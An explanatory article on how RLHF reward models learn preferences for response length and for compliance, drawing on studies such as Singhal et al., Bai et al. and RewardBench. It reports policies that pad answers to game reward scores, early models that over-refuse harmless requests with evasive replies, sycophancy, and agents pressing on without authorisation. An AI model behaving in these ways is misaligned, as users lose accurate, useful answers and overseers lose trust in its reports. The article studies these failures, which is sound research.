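# How reward models overgeneralise from response length and compliance

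## What does a reward model learn from, and what is it later asked to judge?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. The developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that turns people's judgements into a training signal for a language model. In the basic procedure, developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model, usually called the policy at this stage, so that its responses get higher scores.

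Reward models exist because nobody can fully specify what makes a response good. A program can check whether an answer names the right president, but not which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better (the poems are an example from Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A person can still say which poem they prefer, and RLHF needs little more than such preferences from people. The reward model learns from a limited number of these comparisons and then scores responses that nobody has compared. Lambert calls it a proxy objective because its scores at best correlate with what users want.

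If the responses people preferred tended to be longer or to do what the user asked, a reward model can learn to reward length and compliance, even when they no longer indicate a better response.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of response length in RLHF, used three datasets with different sources of labels. In one, human annotators labelled the answers. In another, the labels came from upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In the third, a language model wrote both responses, with prompts that steered one of them towards being unhelpful. Newer datasets often use a language model as the judge. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025)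 trained some of their own reward models on 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. Whatever its source, the label records which response won but not why.

Developers usually build the reward model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number to an existing language model. They read that number at the last token (the last word or word fragment) of the response and use it as the score for the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that this standard method discards the outputs at every earlier token.

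Training also needs a rule that connects scores to labels. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players, a connection that *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives:

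P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. A gap of 0 means a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Bias Substitution* that even a shift that varies from prompt to prompt is undetectable in the data, because the two responses in a pair always share a prompt.

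Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. For a single pair, the quantity to minimise is the pairwise logistic loss:

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response)

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The size of this push is proportional to one minus the predicted probability that the preferred response wins, so a pair ranked wrongly by 1 produces a push about 2.7 times as large as a pair ranked rightly by 1. Most developers go through the data only once because they fear the model will memorise it, though eight of the eighteen best models in one comparison by Malik and colleagues had gone through it twice.

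The loss depends on the label and the score gap, with no term for quality. Using any property of the text that helps predict the label will lower the loss.

### What developers do with the score

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques, which use extra computation to produce a better answer. Malik and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test 113 reward models. They drew 16 responses per prompt from one fixed language model and had each reward model pick the best one.

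Best-of-N selects responses by rank. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how this changes the probability of each response. If a response scores above a fraction U of what the policy would write, selection multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1). With N at 16, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the exact middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. A trait that reliably lifts a response a few places in the ranking can therefore determine what the user sees, even if it adds very little to the score.

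Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Without a brake this can go badly wrong. Lambert mentions policies that ended up repeating text, switching languages or filling their answers with special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise:

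average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how heavily the difference is penalised.

This problem has an exact solution. With some rearranging, the reward and the penalty merge into a single divergence between the policy and a reweighted copy of the starting model, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the reweighted copy:

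π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π₀ the starting model and π* the optimal policy. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Z(x) only rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them higher by 1. With β at 0.5, optimisation multiplies the odds of that response over the other by e², about 7.4, which turns even odds into 88 to 12. The score gap corresponds to a preference of only 73% under the reward model, so the optimised policy amplifies the error, as it does whenever β is below 1.

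Smaller values of β are fairly common. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with β at 0.05, where the formula turns the same advantage into a factor of e²⁰, nearly 500 million. That factor is not a forecast, because PPO approximates the formula only when it runs close to convergence. Reward models also differ in the scale of their scores, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse, so a larger value in their formulas means a stronger pull towards reward.

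### Core features, spurious features and two heuristics

A core feature is a property that makes a response better, such as correctness. A spurious feature correlates with being preferred in the training pairs but does not itself make a response better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) use "causal" for what others call "core". They explain the difference with a thought experiment in which the spurious feature changes, the causal ones stay fixed, and people's preferences should stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues give a definition that relies on observation alone, in which a feature is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and all the other features.

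Length doesn't fit these definitions neatly. Singhal and colleagues grant that optimising for length can be legitimate, because a longer answer may contain more. Annotators also sometimes prefer the longer of two answers with the same content, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their preferences ignore spurious features. Moya and colleagues respond that calling a feature "spurious" reflects a design decision that such correlations should not determine what a deployed model does, whatever their effect on annotators. Padding is the clear case, since two hundred words of restatement make an answer longer without adding content.

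The length heuristic is the rule that the longer of two responses is better. Singhal and colleagues applied it to every pair, picking the longer response and counting how often that choice matched the label. A reward model can follow the rule only partly, adding some points for length to the points it gives for content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as a tendency to give long responses high scores whether or not they are helpful. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that length and score still rise together in recent reward models.

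The compliance heuristic is the rule that a response that does what the user asked is better than one that declines or does less. This rule is right for most requests. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five degrees of compliance: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to something safer, partial compliance that offers general information without usable detail, and full compliance. The study's 480 participants rated 3,840 exchanges and preferred full compliance whether the scenario gave them a harmless motive or a malicious one. Preference labels from raters like these would favour compliance whatever the user's motive.

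Favouring compliance fails when refusing is the better response. One prompt in RewardBench 2 is a request for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. In the benchmark, the correct response is a refusal that warns of infection and scarring, and the other three responses give instructions. A reward model that scored only compliance would always get this item wrong.

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use a similar term, "compliance bias", in a wider sense. They mean the incentive for AI agents (language models that act through software tools) to proceed even when they lack the information or authorisation to do so safely. They find this incentive in benchmarks and product metrics as well as in training. They also argue that the reward signal that teaches a model to agree with users teaches it to press on with tasks, a link they call underexamined.

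Complying with a user's request is different from agreeing with the user's opinion. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, and Shapira and colleagues measure it as the endorsement of a false belief that the prompt conveys. Suppose a user is sure that a proof is correct and asks for a check. A response that works through the proof and reports a mistake complies fully with the request but disagrees with the user. A response could also agree without complying, by declining to check the proof but assuring the user that it looks right. A reward model could favour either trait without the other, so each needs separate evidence.

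### Two kinds of unseen pair

An unseen pair is any preference pair that played no part in training. Many are held-out pairs, which developers set aside from the training dataset. Their texts are new to the model, but they come from the same source and reflect the same labelling habits. If the longer response won 60% of the training pairs, it will win about 60% of the held-out pairs, so the length heuristic will be about as accurate on both sets.

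Other unseen pairs come from sources where the training data's correlation between length and quality is absent or reversed. Picking the longer response is right half the time if length has nothing to do with quality, and only 20% of the time if the shorter response is better in 80% of pairs. A systematic difference between the pairs a reward model trained on and those it must judge is called distribution shift.

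A hypothetical reward model gives 1.5 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every 100 words. On a held-out pair, it scores a correct 150-word answer at 3 and a wrong 100-word answer at 1, and therefore favours the correct answer with 88% confidence. Without the points for length, its confidence would be 82%, so the length heuristic improves the prediction on this pair.

One question in RewardBench 2 is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. A correct 20-word answer states that every angle is below 90° and no two are equal, so the triangle is acute and scalene. A wrong 270-word answer, set out in numbered steps, claims that 80° is greater than 90° (as one of the benchmark's wrong responses does) and concludes that the triangle is obtuse. The correct answer scores 1.7 and the wrong one 2.7. The reward model therefore prefers the wrong answer with 73% confidence, and best-of-N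 would select it over the correct one. Reinforcement learning with β at 0.5 would multiply the wrong answer's odds relative to the correct one by 7.4.

A pair of responses is not necessarily shifted from the training data just because its prompt is new. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from previously unreleased conversations with real users, and leading reward models score some 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. Unfamiliar text may explain part of the drop, but the newer benchmark also has harder tasks, and most of its categories include three wrong responses for each right one instead of one, which lowers the score expected by chance from 50% to 25%.

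The PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues provide better evidence that a mismatch matters. They trained a reward model on one collection of preferences, then used it to train a policy on prompts from a different collection. The policy's results on other benchmarks dropped significantly. The experiment does not isolate length or compliance, and other differences between the collections could be responsible.

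Reinforcement learning also shifts what the reward model has to score, because the changing policy writes responses unlike those in the training pairs. Lamparth and colleagues therefore separate the audit distribution, the responses on which developers check a reward model, from the responses that the trained policy later produces. Lambert makes a related distinction between overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task, and over-optimisation, where the policy does get better at earning reward but the reward was the wrong target. High accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence against overfitting, but the made-up reward model could have it and still get the triangle wrong.

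## How strongly do reward models prefer longer answers?

The most thorough early measurements date from 2023, when Singhal and colleagues trained reward models based on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released that year. LLaMA-7B is weak by present standards, and later reward models give different numbers. The study is still useful because it followed the preference for longer answers from the labels through the reward model to the finished policy.

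### A slight imbalance in the labels

The study's three datasets were WebGPT (19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions), Stack (100,000 pairs of technical answers from StackExchange) and RLCD (40,000 pairs of synthetic chat responses, one of each pair deliberately unhelpful). The preferred response was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Always choosing the longer response would therefore pick the preferred one only a little more often than chance.

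On held-out pairs, the reward models agreed with the label 61.5% of the time for WebGPT, 70% for Stack and 80% for RLCD. The WebGPT model was only six percentage points more accurate than the length heuristic.

The scores followed length far more closely than these figures suggest. Singhal and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between length and score within sets of eight generated responses to the same prompt. This correlation is 1 if the score rises with length in a perfect straight line and 0 if there is no such trend. The average was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so length could account for roughly half the variation in scores on WebGPT, 45% on RLCD and 30% on Stack.

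A 56-to-44 imbalance can lead to a correlation of 0.72 because the two numbers measure different things. If a reward model's scores depended only on length, matching WebGPT's labels would typically require it to score the longer response only about 0.23 points higher, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts 55.7%. The correlation with length would still be close to 1, because nothing else would affect the scores. A high correlation shows that length accounts for most of the differences between scores, even if those differences are all small. The real WebGPT model was partway towards this extreme. It had learned little about which answers people preferred, and much of what it had learned was correlated with length.

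A correlation also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of features that tend to come with it, such as detail. Lamparth and colleagues point out that spurious features usually carry some information about quality, so part of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

Accuracy rose only marginally when Singhal and colleagues switched to LLaMA-2 13B, a base model with nearly twice as many parameters.

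### Which pairs the reward models learned

To see how the correlation arose, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through five epochs (passes through the data) of training. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred one's and averaged the difference over the last four epochs. They call this average the model's confidence in the pair. It is positive if the reward model agrees with the label and negative if it disagrees.

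After training on each label five times, the reward model still gave the two responses in most pairs nearly the same score.

The researchers sorted the pairs into bins by the reward model's confidence in the labelled preference, and found that the share of pairs in which the label favoured the longer response rose steadily with confidence. In the overwhelming majority of pairs at the bottom of the range, which the reward model got wrong by a wide margin, it followed the length heuristic and favoured the longer response when the label favoured the shorter.

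Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy, length-biased pairs had an outsized effect on training. Two further runs fit this idea. When they removed the pairs in the middle of the confidence range and retrained, the remaining pairs still produced the same overall pattern. When they removed the easiest pairs from RLCD, the confidence values clustered more tightly around zero, apparently because the reward model had lost its easiest clue and had not learned a better one.

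### What reinforcement learning did with the preference

PPO made the policy's answers longer on every dataset. With β at 0.04, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and from 203 to 257 on Stack. The Stack average could go no higher because outputs were cut off at about 256 tokens.

When asked a WebGPT question about why adults don't roll out of bed, the policy before PPO answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it added that moving in one's sleep can be uncomfortable, that falling out could cause injury, that some people choose to stay in one position, and that medication might help those who move too much. Not all of the growth was padding. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and ruled out the other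 options in several sentences.

To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket. Gains within a bucket must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, they made up 0.02 points of the total gain of 0.82, or about 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure is higher partly because the length limit left the policy little room to earn reward by writing more.

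The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because few WebGPT answers after PPO were as short as the original ones, so few buckets contained both kinds. The researchers repeated the run with β tripled to 0.12, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens and allowed a fairer comparison. The share was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. The WebGPT gain was much smaller in this run (0.20 points), but most of it still came from length.

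The next experiment dispensed with the learned reward model altogether. The replacement was a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest, at 1, when the answer is exactly the target length, and it falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues compared the resulting policies with the starting model using AlpacaFarm, a simulation in which OpenAI's language models replace human raters. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the learned reward did so in 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

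Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated raters may themselves favour longer answers, in which case both policies could have won because of length alone. Two other results suggest that the raters were not judging only by length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those of the policy trained on the formula. Using the formula without the KL penalty produced even longer answers, but their win rates were only 53% and 51%. On Stack, however, both variants did about as well as PPO. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that the penalty stopped the policy from filling space with repetition and similar shortcuts, so that it could reach the target length only by becoming more descriptive.

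The WebGPT policy trained on the formula also averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward, and won nearly as often. Much of the extra length that the reward model encouraged seems not to have helped the answers win. The raters were not human, so the experiment doesn't show which answers people would have preferred.

The growth in answer length does not depend on PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets. On WebGPT, it raised the average from 100 to 164 tokens.

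### Attempts to hold length down

Singhal and colleagues tried seven interventions. The four applied during PPO were tripling β, rescaling the rewards with a running average and standard deviation, subtracting a length penalty, and swapping overlong outputs for other examples in the batch. In the runs that worked, these usually limited the growth in length. On WebGPT, answers averaged 120 to 128 tokens instead of 230. Answers were still always longer than the starting model's, and reward was always lower than under standard PPO.

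Reward failed to rise during training on WebGPT and Stack with the length penalty, and on Stack and RLCD when long outputs were swapped out. PPO apparently had few ways to raise reward other than lengthening answers. Simulated raters chose the policies trained to limit length over standard PPO between 41% and 49% of the time. The 49% came from rescaled rewards on WebGPT, where answers of 128 tokens practically tied with standard PPO's answers of 230.

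The other three interventions changed the reward model's training data. Length balancing discards pairs until the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. The second method keeps about half of the pairs, and the reported version keeps those with low confidence. The third adds 25% more pairs. In each added pair, the response labelled "preferred" is a previously rejected answer to the prompt, and the one labelled "rejected" is a good answer to a different prompt, so only relevance to the prompt separates them. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs and then the correlation between score and length.

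| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. The balanced WebGPT model was barely better than chance. Some of that loss may come from training on fewer pairs, but it is also consistent with a reward model that had learned little besides length.

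On RLCD, balancing the training pairs so that length no longer predicted the label only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models remain vulnerable to easy features like length even when the data are balanced. However, helpful responses in RLCD may also differ from deliberately unhelpful ones in features such as specific detail. A reward model that learned to reward detail would still score longer responses higher if detailed responses tended to be long. The experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

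Balancing on Stack produced the study's best result. The policy trained with that reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and the simulated raters preferred it to the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the policy trained with balancing won only 44% of the time, and on WebGPT balancing produced no usable policy. Adding mismatched answers was the only change that lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The resulting policies' win rates against standard PPO also varied, from 58% on Stack to 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD.

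### Length bias in the HH data

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which records people's choices between chat responses. When they plotted 4,000 outputs, scores rose with length. They call the correlation strong, but their coefficients on the evaluation data are modest, from about 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the base model.

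The figures may be lower partly because the HH data combine two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons alone, the correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO did not make the answers longer. They attribute this to short responses, such as refusals, often being harmless. A reward model can therefore learn to prefer shorter answers if the labels favour them.

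In experiments by Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning on the HH data increased average answer length by 34% for a policy based on Alpaca (a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions), 7% for plain LLaMA and 2% for BLOOMZ, another open model. The reward models' correlations with length ran in the opposite order, from BLOOMZ with the highest to Alpaca with the lowest. Correlation is evidently a poor guide to how much a policy's answers will lengthen. It doesn't measure how many points an extra sentence earns, and the increase also depends on how readily the policy writes more.

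Shen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty in a summarisation task, where answers are meant to be short. The summaries became more than four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred those from the model trained with the penalty by 58% to 42%.

The bias persisted in reward models built on newer base models. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary reward models on 30,000 pairs from a version of the HH data. The preferred response was longer in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B was right on 81% of those pairs, but on only 57% of the pairs where the rejected response was longer. The figures for Gemma-2-9B were 81% and 48%, so that reward model did slightly worse than chance when the shorter response was better, even though its overall accuracy was 66%.

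Even a model that uses length sensibly will show some gap of this kind when longer responses win more often, because using length makes it more accurate on the pairs where the longer response wins. But a drop in accuracy of 24 to 33 points is large for data in which the longer response wins 58% of the time.

### The shape of the curve

A single correlation can't show whether every extra token adds the same amount to the score. To find out, Zhao and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a reward model's score from response length alone. The network can reproduce only the part of the score that length predicts, but unlike a straight-line fit, it can capture a relationship whose slope changes with length.

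The score rises almost linearly with answer length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve is much flatter, and in some cases it slopes slightly downwards. An extra 40 tokens therefore raises the expected score considerably for a 40-token answer but may not raise it at all for a 200-token one.

The 2026 paper, from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), is the published version of a preprint by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) with the same title. The two versions share the same eight authors and basic method, but their curves differ. The preprint divides the curve into three phases: a nearly straight rise up to 100 tokens, slower and less regular growth from 100 to 200, and above 200 a relation that the researchers could not distinguish from noise. The published version has only two phases and no longer describes the curve as erratic for long responses.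 Between the versions, the team replaced a smaller Qwen model with Gemma and simplified the curve fitting, and either change might have contributed to the difference. Both versions show the rise up to 100 tokens and the flattening afterwards, but the behaviour of long responses is unsettled.

The two versions share a team and a dataset, so they are also not independent confirmations. Their curves extend to only about 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which is short for a response from a current chat assistant. The curves pool responses to different prompts, although Bradley-Terry training makes scores comparable only within a prompt. Differences between prompts could produce some of the scatter at the long end.

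The correlation that Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023 was lowest on Stack, where the starting model's answers averaged 203 tokens, and higher on WebGPT and RLCD, where they averaged 100 and 59. This fits the curve, because the correlation should be weaker where the curve is flat, but three datasets are too few to establish the connection.

### Correlations in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* is the closest recent comparison because it also measures correlation among responses to the same prompt. A small Llama model generated 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions, and five reward models scored them. For the four newer reward models, the average correlation between length and score ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, far below the 2023 range of 0.55 to 0.72.

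Better reward models cannot account for the whole difference. The fifth model in the comparison, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, reached only 0.17 on the same test, although it has a clear length bias by other measures. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with length across the responses in RewardBench 2. The choice of prompts and responses evidently affects the result greatly. On grade-school maths problems, the old and new models were further apart. The OpenAssistant model reached 0.30, while the others ranged from −0.02 to 0.03.

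Pooling responses to different prompts also changes the results. Across all of RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These figures combine differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. Only the second kind affects best-of-N, which always chooses among answers to one prompt.

The newer reward models' preference for longer answers seems weak on average. However, the average can be near zero even if length raises scores on some prompts and lowers them on others, and some of these models now penalise correct answers for being wordy.

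## Do reward models treat doing what is asked as always better?

Some reward models favour compliance even when a refusal would be better. Others favour refusing harmless requests, and some handle both cases well. The direction of the error depends heavily on the training data, and a single accuracy figure can hide it.

### How a preference for compliance can arise

In ordinary helpfulness data, people ask for recipes, code or advice, and the annotator usually picks the better of two attempts. These pairs don't train a reward model to favour attempting the task, because a bonus for attempting raises both scores equally and leaves the gap unchanged. The model can learn how to score declining only from pairs in which one response attempts the task and the other declines, and annotators nearly always prefer the attempt in those pairs.

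Suppose the attempt wins 98% of such pairs. If the responses differ in no other way, a bonus of about 3.9 points for attempting fits the labels best, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into a 98% chance of winning. A reward model that applied the same bonus to a request for help with a burglary would predict a 98% chance that a burglary guide beats a refusal. To avoid this, it must learn a separate penalty for attempting harmful requests. Data without harmful requests can't determine that penalty, so a reward model that applies the 3.9-point bonus everywhere has just as low a loss on such data as one that has learned the distinction.

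Adding harmful requests, with refusals as the preferred responses, makes the second number negative but doesn't determine which requests count as harmful. Words like "kill" and "steal" are common in harmful requests, so a reward model that relies on them can fit the training pairs well and still favour refusing a harmless question that contains them. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for this problem in language models, defines over-refusal as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one exists. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods.

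### What happened with the helpful and harmless data

Anthropic's HH dataset contains both kinds of lesson, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to language models and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness but only 2,000 on harmlessness.

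The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other.

A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to the harmful requests would choose correctly about half the time. To do worse, it must have applied a rule from the helpfulness data that usually gave the wrong answer. A preference for compliance is an obvious candidate, but a preference for longer responses may also have contributed, since refusals are often short.

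Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data helped, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues made each harmlessness comparison count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model trained on the mixture may first classify the conversation and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may simply be better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

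The mixture didn't stop the policy from becoming overcautious. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Answering a harmful request with "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score, and it only requires the policy to recognise that the request is harmful, which takes less skill than being helpful.

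The labelling instructions made the problem worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful response, so the models learned what to avoid but, after the first turn of a conversation, had no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains why the request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

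*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from Anthropic, also attributes the problem to the labels. Earlier crowdworkers had judged only which response was more harmful, which likely produced many comparisons that favoured evasive answers and led the reward models to reward evasiveness. In new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The harmlessness ratings of two policies fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the policy trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data had become more evasive, while the one trained only for helpfulness had become more willing to assist with dangerous tasks.

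A preference for attempting the task can also cause errors when nothing harmful is at stake. Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter reward model reached 86% accuracy on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In each of its three most confident errors, it preferred a thorough-sounding but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other describes the Electoral College in detail but gets the number of electors wrong. The reward model strongly preferred the second. The user had expressed no opinion, so this error isn't sycophancy. Bai and colleagues note that people wrote the misleading response, while language models wrote all the training responses, so the unfamiliar text may have contributed to the error.

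### Measuring the two errors separately

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 reward models on a benchmark whose safety section has 740 pairs of responses. A refusal is the right choice in 490 of them. In the other 250, the right choice is to answer a harmless question that contains an alarming word. These questions come from XSTest, which also supplied 154 of the prompts that models should refuse.

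Refusing is the right response in 66% of the 740 pairs and complying in the other 34%, so a reward model that always preferred refusing would have much higher overall accuracy than one that always preferred complying. The table therefore reports the two groups separately, as the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the right response higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Refusing dangerous requests | Refusing offensive requests | Refusing unsafe XSTest prompts | Answering harmless XSTest prompts |
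|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 25.0 | 61.0 | 51.3 | 92.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 |

UltraRM preferred the harmful answer for 82% of the dangerous requests, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred a refusal for 58% of the harmless XSTest questions. But neither model followed a fixed rule. If UltraRM had always favoured compliance, it would have scored zero on the unsafe XSTest prompts instead of 66%. ArmoRM and Starling did well on both harmful and harmless requests, so a reward model can avoid one error without making the other.

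Lambert and colleagues attribute the results of UltraRM and Zephyr-7B-Gemma to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Two earlier versions of the Zephyr chat model, which differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, scored 74% and 61% on the benchmark's safety section. Lambert and colleagues link this gap to the removal of refusals from the dataset.

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and the Zephyr models are chat models trained with DPO, not reward models in the usual sense. To score a response with one of them, the benchmark takes the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the model that training started from. The score is β times the logarithm of this ratio, plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. It measures how far DPO has pushed the chat model towards or away from refusing. Qwen and Zephyr-7B-Gemma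 erred in opposite directions, so the training method alone doesn't determine which error a model makes.

*RM-Bench* (2024) also reports separate results for requests that models should refuse. The newer RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether reward models wrongly prefer responses that comply. Each of its 450 safety items has one correct response, which declines at least in part, and three incorrect ones that comply. A reward model that always preferred complying would score zero on these items. One that always preferred refusing would score 100%, even though it would also prefer refusals of harmless requests.

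The 21 leading models listed by Malik and colleagues scored between 88% and 97% on these safety items, compared with 35% to 66% on following precise instructions. If the models had strongly favoured compliance with plainly harmful requests, their safety scores would have been much lower.

The safety items may be easier than they look. Most recent language models refused correctly, so Malik and colleagues had to collect the wrong, compliant responses from a wider pool, including models with deliberately weak safeguards and others whose safeguards they bypassed with system prompts. A reward model could mark down some of these responses for poor writing or an odd style without recognising that the request was harmful.

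The answer key also contains some errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies a statistical method from educational testing, flagged six of the 450 safety items. In one, the user asks for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The response marked correct refuses on copyright grounds, and one of those marked wrong offers a short fan-fiction outline, so the benchmark gives credit for over-refusal on this item. The six items together could change a model's score by little more than one percentage point.

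Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which allows a cleaner comparison of training data. They trained each of five base models on two collections of preferences, Tulu and Skywork. For every base model, the best reward model trained on Skywork scored five to nine points higher on safety than the best one trained on Tulu. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, the scores were 92.0% and 86.7%. Skywork has 80,000 pairs and Tulu has 270,000, so the advantage can't come from more data. The benchmark can't be used to tell whether the reward models trained on Skywork also refuse too many harmless requests.

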